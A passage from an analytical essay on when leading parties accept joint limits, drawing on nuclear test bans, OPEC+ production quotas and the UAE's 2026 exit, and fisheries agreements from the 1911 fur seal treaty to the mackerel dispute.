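The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Fear of radioactive fallout made a ban popular around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing on its own, shortly before a large American test series, Hardtack, was due to begin.

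That same month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported to the National Security Council on what a halt would mean. The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* predicted that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of warhead by the end of the year, but that the Soviets would then improve faster because they were further behind. The explosive power of a warhead of any given weight has a practical limit. American designers were already close to that limit for heavy warheads, so further tests of those would mostly help the Soviets catch up. If testing went on indefinitely, both countries would end up with comparable weapons and differ only in when they got them.

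The panel could not agree whether a halt would be a net military advantage. A White House science office paper that summer, forwarded in *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*, argued that it would, because more tests would improve American weapons but not the country's position relative to the Soviet Union, and might worsen that position. The paper added that stopping earlier would have preserved a much larger lead.

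Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Donald Quarles of the Defense Department disagreed. They accepted that the United States was ahead, but Quarles argued that the two countries needed different weapons. The Soviets had proven warheads of up to four megatons and the means to deliver them. The Americans still wanted light warheads for submarine missiles and for shooting down incoming missiles, and light warheads were the area with the most left to learn. A freeze can therefore hurt a leader that has not yet finished the weapon it most needs.

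The record of their discussion, which Dulles (1958) sent to the president in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, also covers a possible halt to missile tests. The Soviets seemed to be well ahead in long-range missiles, so a halt might have left them with a working missile and the United States without one. James Killian, the president's science adviser, favored stopping nuclear tests but worried that Moscow might call for a ban on missile tests too. Killian's committee thought acting quickly on nuclear tests would make it harder for the Soviets to link the two.

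In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries held more tests in September and October, before the pause was due to start. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that Eisenhower had already been willing in July to let the Atomic Energy Commission add to Hardtack any tests it really needed.

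### The Soviet return to testing in 1961

The moratorium rested on separate announcements by each government while negotiators in Geneva tried to write a treaty. They never agreed on inspections, and on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. It set off about 50 explosions, the largest of which yielded nearly 60 megatons.

Two weeks later, on September 15, the United States responded with a small underground explosion in Nevada. But it did not test in the atmosphere until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed. President Kennedy was reluctant, and the old Pacific test sites were too small and too close to inhabited islands. In February, Britain finally let the Americans use Christmas Island, as Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported.

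Most American experts believed that the Soviets must have prepared for at least a year to test at such a pace, according to Time's *The Atom*. The moratorium banned only test explosions, so scientists could still design warheads, build devices and prepare test sites.

Bethe chaired another panel to study the results. It found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some. Soviet designers now got much more explosive power for a given weight, and their fission triggers for hydrogen bombs were better than the American ones. The United States still had more weapons and, overall, better ones.

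Kennedy concluded that a treaty would need inspections to catch preparations for a test as well as the test itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States needed to test energetically in every environment to stay superior. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the country would run greater risks without a test ban than with one.

Khrushchev publicly blamed the West for threatening war over Germany. The Soviet military had also been pressing for more tests. Khrushchev had another reason to dislike inspections. He later wrote in a memoir that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union was behind and had been exaggerating its strength, so secrecy protected it, but secrecy also made Soviet promises harder to trust.

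### A partial ban, then a complete one

By 1963 the two sides had narrowed their dispute over inspections. The Americans had once wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, but Kennedy was now willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but leaving underground tests legal. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

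The partial ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the superpowers, which made underground tests routine. It could burden newcomers more, because underground tests cost more. Kennedy wanted to discourage newcomers, above all China, and feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Soviet diplomats had argued in the mid-1950s that a test ban would hold back countries that did not yet have the bomb.

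China and France called the treaty hypocritical and refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50 in the South Pacific. The United States and the Soviet Union had together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone. The followers had good reason to think the leaders wanted to stop everyone else after learning most of what they needed.

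The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all signed it, but the US Senate rejected it and it has never taken effect. Britain and France are now the only countries with nuclear weapons whose ratifications still stand.

A complete test ban favors the country with the most test data. Scientists can check computer simulations against the results of past explosions, and a country with hundreds of results can do this much better than one with a few dozen. In *Experts* (2025), Losey reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up.

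The opposing argument is that the leader's advantage decays during a halt. Plutonium and explosives age, and the people who designed and tested the warheads retire. Bethe's panel warned in 1958 that American weapons laboratories would deteriorate during a halt, and that the speed would depend partly on whether their staff thought the halt was permanent. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosion since 1992 and relies on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

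But aging affects every country's warheads and laboratories, so it does not necessarily shrink the leader's advantage. The leader loses ground if its weapons are more delicate than its rivals', or if a rival is secretly testing. American officials now make the second argument. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether the order meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests, and the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025) tried to make sense of the order in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*.

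In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would return to nuclear testing, but not to huge atmospheric explosions. He accused China of a small underground test in June 2020. China denied it, and neither the Center for Strategic and International Studies nor the test-ban treaty's monitoring organization found convincing evidence of one, according to the AFP report in *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026). Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat* reports that another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, later told senators that not testing put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, but that the government had not decided what form a test program would take.

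On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the suspicions about China. The United States has not announced any new nuclear explosion of its own.

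### When a freeze keeps a lead

Without the moratorium, both sides would probably have spent those three years testing, so the American lead might have shrunk anyway, although it was natural after 1961 to blame the moratorium. In the following example, physics sets a limit of 100. The leader has reached 80 and the follower 50, and each year of testing closes a quarter of a country's remaining distance to the limit. The table shows where they stand after four years.

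| What happens | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test throughout | 93.7 | 84.2 | 9.5 |
| Neither tests | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Three-year pause, then the follower tests alone for a year | 80 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| The same, but the follower fits two years' progress into that year | 80 | 71.9 | 8.1 |

A pause that lasts preserves the whole lead. Even if the follower breaks it after three years, the leader is still further ahead than if both had tested throughout. The leader does worse only if the follower makes more than about 1.8 years' worth of progress in the year before the leader responds. This is why the Soviet preparations and the slow American response mattered so much.

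The example also assumes that the leader loses no knowledge. If its usable knowledge fell by 5 points a year while the follower's stayed the same, four years without tests would cut the lead from 30 to 10, almost as much as constant testing would. A leader that accepts a freeze therefore has reason to keep its designers employed and its test sites ready, but its rivals may see this as preparation for a breakout.

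## Oil: the producer that carries the cut and the producer that leaves

The second premise of the case for refusing a joint limit is that the leader values its loss above its share of the joint benefit. Oil is a convenient test because both the loss and the benefit are measured in dollars. Five governments founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. Since 2016 its members have also coordinated output with Russia and other producers as OPEC+. The leader here is the producer with the most spare capacity, Saudi Arabia.

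### Why a large producer may cut alone

Drivers and factories keep using oil when it gets more expensive, so a small drop in supply can raise the price a lot. In late 1973 OPEC cut output by 4 million barrels a day during the Arab-Israeli war, and the price rose from $3.29 a barrel to $11.58, according to the Middle East Institute's *OPEC and OPEC+* (2025). The price usually rises much less after a cut, but the increase doesn't have to be that large for the cut to pay.

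Suppose the world uses 100 barrels a day at $50 each, and every barrel withheld adds $5 to the price. One large exporter pumps 15 barrels and five small ones pump 3 each. Producers outside the group pump the other 70 whatever happens.

| Who cuts | Price | Large producer's revenue | Each small producer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50.00 | $750 | $150 |
| The large producer alone, by 2.5 barrels | $62.50 | $781 | $188 |
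| All six, by a third | $100.00 | $1,000 | $200 |
| All but one small producer, by a third | $95.00 | $950 | $190, or $285 for the one that doesn't cut |

The large producer gains $31 a day by cutting alone, because it gets the higher price on the 12.5 barrels it still sells. Each small producer gains $38 without cutting. If only one small producer cut a barrel, its revenue would drop from $150 to $110.

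Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in 1966 in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, a paper on military spending in NATO. The member that values a shared benefit most will pay for some of it even without help, which leaves the smaller members little reason to add more. The large member pays more than its share, and the group still gets less than it would choose if everyone contributed. In the oil example, all six producers do best when they all cut by a third, but each small producer would rather let the other five make the cuts.

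Whether a producer gains by cutting output alone depends on its market share. In 2025, Saudi Arabia pumped 9.3 million of the world's roughly 80 million barrels of crude a day and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) pumped 3.4 million, according to US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates reported by PortNews. Leaving aside production costs and later sales of the same oil, withholding a barrel raises Saudi revenue if the price rises by more than about 8.6% for each 1% of world supply lost. For the UAE, the price would have to rise by more than 23%. Both countries had a lot of spare capacity, but higher prices would have made up for much less of the UAE's lost sales.

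### The Saudi cut of the 1980s and the price war that ended it

High prices in the 1970s encouraged consumers to switch to other fuels and companies to drill where it was expensive, such as in the North Sea. By the early 1980s OPEC was losing customers, and in 1982 it began giving each member a quota. Saudi Arabia acted as the "swing producer", adjusting its own output to offset changes in other producers' output.

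Many of the others exceeded their quotas, and Iran was among the persistent offenders. The UAE often did so too, partly because of a dispute over whether its quota covered the whole federation or only Abu Dhabi, the emirate with nearly all the oil (Krane, Coates Ulrichsen and Finley, 2023, *Should Abu Dhabi Quit OPEC?*). Saudi output fell year after year, and by the summer of 1985 it was a fraction of its 1981 level, but prices kept falling.

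The example shows why this became intolerable for Saudi Arabia, which was mostly losing customers to its competitors. If other producers replace half of what the large exporter withholds, each barrel it withholds adds only $2.50 to the price. Cutting one barrel now lowers its revenue from $750 to $735, and further cuts lower it more.

In 1985 it stopped. It raised output and began selling crude through "netback" contracts, which replaced the official price with a formula. Refiners paid whatever their gasoline and other products sold for, minus transport, refining costs and an agreed profit. Because that profit was guaranteed, they had an incentive to process more crude. The extra fuel pushed down the price of their products, which lowered the price of crude under the formula. Over the decade, the price of oil dropped from about $40 a barrel to $10.

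A price war hurts everyone who sells oil, including the country that starts it. But Saudi Arabia's long restraint had made retaliation cheaper. By 1985 it was selling so little oil that a lower price cost it less than it would have in 1981, and it had a great deal of idle capacity to bring back.

The price war of 2020 was much shorter. Russia refused to join deeper cuts in March, as the pandemic was destroying demand, and Saudi Arabia responded by pumping as much as it could. Krane and colleagues describe this as a way to force other producers back into negotiations. By April, under pressure from the United States, OPEC+ had agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day. Once the others were cutting too, Saudi Arabia was again willing to carry more than its share. It cut another 1 million barrels a day on its own in June, according to World Pipelines' *The 11th OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial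 Meeting concludes*.

The second premise therefore fails for Saudi Arabia in some periods and holds in others. In the 1980s, more of the benefit went to countries that didn't cut production.

### Does OPEC really hold back oil?

Some economists doubt that OPEC restrains output much. The Cato Institute (2023) compared quotas with production from 1993 to 2007 and found that members exceeded their quotas nearly 80% of the time. When OPEC changed a quota, members on average carried out only 29% of the change in the month it took effect. Compliance looked better from 2017 to 2022, but some members' quotas in those years were higher than what they could produce. The political scientist Jeff Colgan regards OPEC as a political club that brings its members prestige. If he is right, the quotas may mostly reflect what governments intended to pump anyway.

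A country can exceed its quota and still hold back oil, though. One that can produce 10 barrels, has a quota of 8 and pumps 8.5 is cheating but still holding back 1.5. Idle capacity is therefore better evidence of restraint. By Cato's own figures, Saudi Arabia used 84% of its capacity on average from 2003 to 2022, while members other than Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE used 98.5% of theirs. Saudi Arabia produced 35% of OPEC's oil but held 75% of the group's spare capacity.

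The skeptics are probably right about most members but less convincing about Saudi Arabia. They point out that since 1993 Saudi output has varied from month to month about as much as American output, which no one coordinates. That doesn't rule out Saudi restraint, because a country can hold back the same large amount every month. *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (Galkin, Atalla and Ren, 2018) found that from 2000 to 2016 Iran and the smaller Gulf members tended to overproduce when others did, while Saudi Arabia reacted less and leaned more toward stabilizing the market. The study comes partly from a research center in Riyadh, but its findings on Saudi Arabia fit the figures on idle capacity.

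It is harder to tell whether this restraint pays. OPEC cut output by 5% in 2016, and its revenue rose by 29% the next year, according to Krane and colleagues. For revenue to rise that much on 5% less output, prices would have to rise by about 36%, and the cut was only one cause of the increase. The Middle East Institute estimates that OPEC+ made prices about 6% higher from 2017 to 2020 than they would otherwise have been. Selling 5% less oil at a price 6% higher leaves revenue almost unchanged, although the producer still has the unsold oil.

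By the EIA's estimates, Saudi Arabia left about a fifth of its capacity idle in 2025, and a 6% higher price would not make up for the lost sales. But it would hardly have pumped at full capacity even without an agreement, since its own extra oil would have lowered the price. A leader may also accept a limit for reasons other than revenue. Saudi Arabia values having a cushion against sudden shortages and the influence that comes with leading the group.

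### Baselines, outside estimates and late repayment

OPEC+ ministers set a country's quota by subtracting the agreed cut from its baseline. For several years, the baseline for most members was their output in October 2018, when production was relatively unrestricted, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*. This suited countries whose fields later declined. A country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day but a capacity of only 1.8 million could accept a cut of 100,000 barrels a day and still pump all it could. A country that had expanded since 2018 had to leave its new wells idle.

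The UAE had expanded its production capacity, and in 2021 it walked out of talks on raising output because it wanted a higher baseline. Trend (2026), citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that the compromise that secured its agreement raised its baseline from 3.17 million barrels a day to 3.5 million from May 2022. If every member had to cut by 10%, the UAE could sell about 300,000 more barrels a day than under the old baseline. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait also got increases, though smaller in percentage terms, which made the concession to the UAE easier for them to accept but weakened the overall limit.

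In 2023 ministers raised the UAE's baseline again and lowered those of Nigeria and Angola, where output was falling. Angola objected to its lower baseline and left OPEC at the start of 2024. The UAE, by contrast, had complained that its baseline didn't count all the capacity it had built.

OPEC compiles estimates of its members' output from "secondary sources", outside organizations that track production, rather than relying on the members' own figures. One of these organizations is Argus Media, which published *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025).

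Members that exceed their quotas are supposed to submit compensation plans, which are schedules of extra cuts to offset the surplus. For example, a country that pumps 100,000 barrels a day over its quota for six months might have to stay 100,000 below it for the next six. Even if it makes all the extra cuts, it has in effect borrowed sales from the other members without interest. OPEC has no formal penalty for members that don't make them. In May 2025 ministers were still urging overproducers to honor their pledges, and Argus Media named Kazakhstan and Iraq as the most consistent offenders since the start of 2024. TASS's *OPEC+ reaffirms commitment to existing oil production agreement through 2026* reports that ministers again stressed the "critical importance" of compensation in June 2026.

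### Why the UAE left

A country with large reserves may wait a long time to sell the oil it leaves in the ground. Suppose it has 50 years of oil left at full output and plans to return to full output as soon as a cut ends. A barrel it withholds today then comes out at the end of those 50 years. At a constant price of $70 and a discount rate of 5%, that barrel is worth about $6 now. It may be worth less if the world has switched to other fuels by then.

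Low costs strengthen the case for pumping more. A low-cost producer still makes money at prices that drive higher-cost rivals out of business, and cheap oil slows the switch to alternatives.

Saudi Arabia also has large reserves that are cheap to produce, but its government needed oil at about $90 a barrel to balance its budget in 2024. The UAE is much richer per person, has a more diversified economy and can balance its budget at a much lower price. Krane and colleagues saw this as a basic division within OPEC+. Most members wanted high prices soon, while the UAE preferred to sell more oil and invest the money in the rest of its economy.

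Abu Dhabi's state oil company had a $150 billion spending plan, and the UAE said its capacity had reached 4.85 million barrels a day. The EIA's estimate of that capacity was much lower. The National puts the UAE's quota at 3.4 million barrels a day.

| Millions of barrels a day | Capacity | Quota or 2025 output | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, its own figure | 4.85 | 3.4 | 30% |
| UAE, EIA estimate | 4.2 | 3.4 | 19% |
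| Saudi Arabia, EIA estimate | 11.6 | 9.3 | 20% |

The UAE was carrying a far heavier burden for its size than Saudi Arabia by its own figure, but about the same burden for its size by the American estimates. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since the EIA counts only the output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain without damaging its fields. A government that wants a larger quota also has reason to choose a generous definition.

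In 2023 Krane and colleagues estimated that leaving OPEC could bring the UAE an extra $50 billion to $70 billion a year by 2028. Selling 2 million barrels a day at roughly $70 to $95 each would bring in that much, so the estimate allows for little drop in price from the extra oil. They also warned that Saudi Arabia might start a price war or, less probably, restrict trade and air travel.

On April 28, 2026 the UAE announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, after 59 years of membership. War with Iran had begun two months earlier and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil. Emirati output had fallen by 45% in March, to 1.89 million barrels a day. This was so far below the UAE's quota that the quota wasn't holding back any oil, and leaving had almost no effect on the market. Saudi Arabia could not easily retaliate by flooding the market, because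 it had to send its exports through a pipeline to the Red Sea.

The war makes it hard to say how much the quota mattered. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London research institute, thought the exit had always been more a question of timing than intent, and the 2021 walkout supports that view. But the UAE stayed for five years after that dispute, and it also quarrelled with Saudi Arabia over Yemen, trade and where companies put their regional headquarters. The quota was a lasting reason for the UAE to leave, and the war made it unusually easy to do so.

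If a member leaves OPEC+ and the others keep cutting, it loses only the price support that its own cut provided. For the UAE, with about 4% of world output, that was a small part of the group's total support. If Saudi Arabia left, most of the group's restraint would end. The second premise therefore fits the UAE better than it fits Saudi Arabia, even though both had large amounts of idle capacity.

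By November 2026 the UAE had raised its output to record levels, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. It can now benefit from any price increase that OPEC+ achieves, without cutting its own output. Based on 2025 figures, its exit also reduced OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, so the remaining members must cut more deeply to get the same effect.

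### The first independent audit

OPEC+ had already begun to change the rule that the UAE disliked. In November 2025 ministers approved a plan to base quotas from 2027 on each country's maximum sustainable capacity, the average output it could reach within 90 days and keep up for a year, with planned maintenance included. The Dallas consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton would assess 19 of the 22 countries. Russia and Venezuela objected to an American firm seeing their data, so another company would assess them. Iran's figure would be its average output from August to October 2026, which turned out to be during wartime.

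The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", the part of the business that finds and extracts oil. The process removes a large part of the penalty for expanding, but it also encourages everyone to expand. Suppose two countries can each produce 5 million barrels a day and share a total quota of 8 million in proportion to their capacity, so each pumps 4 million. If one raises its capacity to 6 million, its quota rises to about 4.4 million and the other's falls to about 3.6 million. If the other then expands to match, both return to 4 million, and each has paid for another million barrels a day of capacity that it can't use.

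PE Media Network warns that producers may race to build capacity, and that prices could crash if they release the extra oil. Countries can ask for a new assessment every year, so they are rewarded quickly for building capacity. Fishing quotas based on past catches create a similar problem by rewarding boats that fished heavily.

Iraq disputed its result. The consultants put its capacity at about 4.9 million barrels a day, while its oil minister insisted on 5.2 million. If quotas were set 10% below capacity and oil sold at $70 a barrel, that difference would be worth about $7 billion a year. According to Gulf News' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership after Saudi Arabia rejects higher oil quota*, a deputy prime minister then said that Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, more than the oil minister had said the country could produce.

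The prospect of a higher baseline may also affect what governments report. Iraq told OPEC that it had pumped 4.888 million barrels a day in October 2026. Outside sources estimated 4.491 million, and its limit was 4.431 million, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*. Iraq thus reported a much larger breach than the outside estimates showed. A country that wants a higher capacity figure has reason to report high output, even though this makes its breach look larger.

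Ministers met online on November 29, 2026. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, reported that Iraq had held up the assessment. But OPEC said in a statement, quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), that the participating countries had endorsed the outcome "as a reference for determining 2027 production baselines". It added that some countries had asked for further talks with the consultants, to finish by the end of March 2027. Ministers have not yet set new quotas and will decide on production levels on June 6, or earlier if the market allows.

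The next day, Gulf News relayed a Reuters report that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership or leaving, after Saudi officials had refused it a higher ceiling. The Iraqi oil ministry denied this and called the disagreement "purely technical", according to Yeni Şafak's *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*. In June, the ministry had also denied plans to leave, according to Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026).

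Iraq has seen the UAE leave and then raise its output, which makes the threat more believable. But oil exports bring in about 90% of Iraq's revenue, so a price war would hurt it far more than the UAE. Iraq also has less unused capacity to gain from because, by the outside estimates, it was already pumping more than 90% of what the auditors thought it could sustain.

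## Fisheries: paid restraint, catch history and bans

A captain who catches three times as much as the others loses the most from a rule that gives every boat the same quota. Johnson and Libecap (1982), in *Contracting Problems and Regulation*, argued that this is one reason fishermen often reject limits that would benefit them as a group. Their main case was the Texas shrimp fishery, where some captains consistently did better than others. Shrimpers there tended to accept rules such as closed seasons, which left the best captains ahead, and to resist limits on each boat's catch.

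Suppose the best captain lands 30 tonnes a year and nine others land 10 each. An equal quota lets the stock recover, and eventually every boat lands 14 tonnes. The nine gain 36 tonnes between them and the captain loses 16, so the nine could compensate the captain and still gain. But they would have to agree on who pays, and keep paying every year. Johnson and Libecap thought such payments were hard to administer.

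Even fishermen who would gain from catch limits may not trust the promise of a larger catch later. In the 1990s, scientists told New England's fishermen that short-term cuts would rebuild the stock and raise their catches, but the fishermen fought the cuts. Jonathan Adler, a law professor, blames their incentives rather than shortsightedness. Under the rules of the time, a boat that left fish in the sea had no special claim to them later.

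### Paying the seal hunters

In 1911 four governments found an effective way to pay for restraint in hunting northern fur seals. The seals breed on a few North Pacific islands, which then belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could easily spare because one adult male mates with many females. Hunters at sea shot any seal they saw, including nursing mothers, and lost some of the bodies. The herds were shrinking fast. Most of the schooners hunting at sea were Canadian or Japanese.

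The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 banned sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel, except by indigenous hunters in small canoes without firearms. In return, the United States and Russia each agreed to give 15% of the skins they took on their islands every year to Canada (represented by Britain) and another 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a small herd, agreed to give 10% of the skins from it to each of the other three.

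A percentage of the skins gave the former hunters a stake in the herd's recovery, but the United States could have avoided giving up any skins by not killing seals. The treaty therefore guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 skins each in any year when the Americans killed seals commercially. If the Americans took 10,000 skins, each of the two got 1,500. If they took 4,000, each got 1,000 instead of 600. In a year with no commercial killing, each got $10,000, unless the herd had fallen below 100,000. In the last ten years of the 15-year treaty, Russia and Japan had to kill at least 5% of their herds each year, with similar exceptions.

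The United States also paid Canada and Japan $200,000 each at the start, as an advance on their skins. In 1912 Congress suspended commercial killing for five years, so the guaranteed annual payments of $10,000 came due.

The Americans also needed protection in case the hunters took the money and kept hunting. Any party's navy could seize a ship caught sealing at sea, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. All four countries closed their ports to such ships and banned imports of skins that lacked an official mark. This shut poachers out of London, the main market for sealskins.

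The American herd grew from roughly 200,000 in 1912 to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan gave notice in 1940 that it would withdraw, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, and the treaty ended the next year. The same countries signed a new one in 1957, with the Soviet Union in place of Russia and Canada acting for itself, according to the *Protocol Amending the Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*. The herd later declined again, partly because American managers culled females in the 1950s and 1960s.

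The treaty compensated Canada and Japan for giving up a profitable method, hunting at sea. They were the leaders in the sense that they had the most productive fleets for it, and the United States had already forbidden its own citizens to hunt that way. Their lead brought them only income, so skins and cash could fully replace it. If the skins had stopped coming, Canada and Japan could also have sent their schooners out again within a season or two. A leader that permanently loses its advantage while waiting for installments can't make a comparable threat.

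### Shares based on past catch

Most fishing agreements compensate the biggest fleets by giving them the biggest quotas. In 1983 the European Community, now the European Union, gave each member a fixed percentage of each stock, based mainly on catches from 1973 to 1978. It made allowances for regions that depended heavily on fishing and for fleets that had lost access to distant waters. Ministers still argue every December about the total catch, but these shares rarely change. The percentages work much like OPEC+'s old baselines and also go out of date, in this case when the fish move.

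New Zealand in 1986 and Iceland in stages from the 1970s went further and gave individual fishing businesses shares of the catch limit that they could sell or lease. Economists call these shares individual transferable quotas, or "catch shares". A company with a 2% share can land 200 tonnes when the limit is 10,000 tonnes, and 240 tonnes if it rises to 12,000.

Quota trading provides much of the compensation that Johnson and Libecap thought so difficult to arrange. The captain in the example could buy 16 tonnes of quota from the owners of less productive boats, who would then be paid for fishing less. If shares were based on past catch, the captain would get most of that quota free.

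The way a quota is defined determines who bears the risk of later cuts. New Zealand first promised quotas in tonnes, so the government had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to reduce the catch. In 1990 it switched to percentages of the total allowed catch, which passed that cost on to quota owners. The government also had to compensate Māori, because it had ignored their fishing rights under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi when it handed out quota. A 1992 settlement gave them money to buy half of a large fishing company, plus 20% of the quota for any species later added to the quota system.

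Critics complain that basing shares on past catch rewards whoever fished hardest. Suppose a fishery has two identical boats, and both expect the government to base permanent shares on the next three years' catch. If one holds back and lands 50 tonnes a year while the other lands 100, the careful one gets only a third of the fishery. Governments can reduce this problem by choosing years that have already passed, but then newcomers have to pay for access. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen by making them pay for access that others had received free because of their fishing in the early 1980s.

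### Do tradable shares protect fish?

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. Only 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. The study counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its previous record. By that measure, about 27% of all fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among those with catch shares was about half the rate among the rest.

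Countries may have introduced catch shares mainly where fisheries were already healthier, so the study also matched catch-share fisheries with similar ones in the same ecosystem or of the same species. Among fisheries without catch shares, the proportion that had collapsed rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year. Each year under catch shares offset roughly that increase. In a simulation where every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% had collapsed by 2003.

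That simulation extrapolates a long way from 121 fisheries, many of them in rich countries that enforce their rules well. Catch is also a poor measure of how many fish are left, because a strict quota can make a recovering stock look collapsed. Costello and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it would make catch shares look less effective than they are. Catch shares come with a limit on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries lacked, so some of the benefit may come from the limit itself.

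Later researchers were more cautious. Timothy Essington found in 2010 that catch shares in North America made catches steadier from year to year but did not consistently increase the number of fish. Michael Melnychuk and colleagues reported in 2012 that fisheries with individual quotas were better at keeping to their catch limits, but again found little sign of larger stocks. Catch shares probably help prevent overfishing, mostly by making a sensible limit easier to keep.

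An owner might also prefer to fish out a slow-growing stock. If the fish multiply by 2% a year and money in the bank earns 5%, it can pay to catch everything now and invest the proceeds. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, published in Choices, raises this argument against private quotas. The worry is an old one, and Costello and colleagues have replied that such cases are rare in practice. The last fish are usually expensive to find, so wiping out a stock is less profitable than comparing the two rates suggests.

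### Whaling: a ban without compensation

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Many of the countries in favor had no whaling industry, and the commission offered nothing to those that did. Its rules exempted any member that objected in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so.

The United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing quotas in American waters unless it accepted the ban. Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and give up commercial whaling, partly to keep the quotas, but the United States phased them out anyway by 1988 to make room for its own fleet. Japan then hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to stop its Antarctic program, and in 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling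 in its own waters.

Norway kept its objection to the whaling ban and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected, so it left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Whaling is still far smaller than it was in the early 1960s, when fleets killed more than 50,000 whales a year. Much of the decline came before the ban, because few whales were left. But the countries that opted out have mostly hunted in or near their own waters, and no large fleet hunts in the Antarctic now. A ban without compensation can therefore last if the activity is losing money and the countries that leave can't easily undo what the others have achieved.

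### The mackerel dispute

Mackerel fishing in the north-east Atlantic is still profitable. For years Norway and the EU, which then included Britain, had the main fleets. In the late 2000s more of the fish began to feed around Iceland, which had never had a share. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catch limits, reports that Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008 (*Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a*, 2025). The Faroe Islands' catch then rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011.

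The newcomers could fairly say that the fish were now in their waters. They also had reason to catch as many as possible, because a long record of large catches would strengthen their claim to a share. The established fleets could have made room by cutting their own quotas, but were reluctant to give up enough. Each side set its own quota, and since 2010 catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39% on average.

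| Mackerel, in tonnes | Advised maximum | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) |
| 2026 | 174,357 | not agreed | – |

In September 2025, ICES advised cutting the catch to 174,357 tonnes because the number of spawning fish had fallen below the level at which the stock can reliably replace itself. That December, Norway, Britain, the Faroes and Iceland agreed on a higher limit of 299,010 tonnes. ICES estimated a 57% chance that the number of spawning fish would still be below that level in 2027 with the agreed catch, compared with 50% if governments followed its advice and 39% with no fishing.

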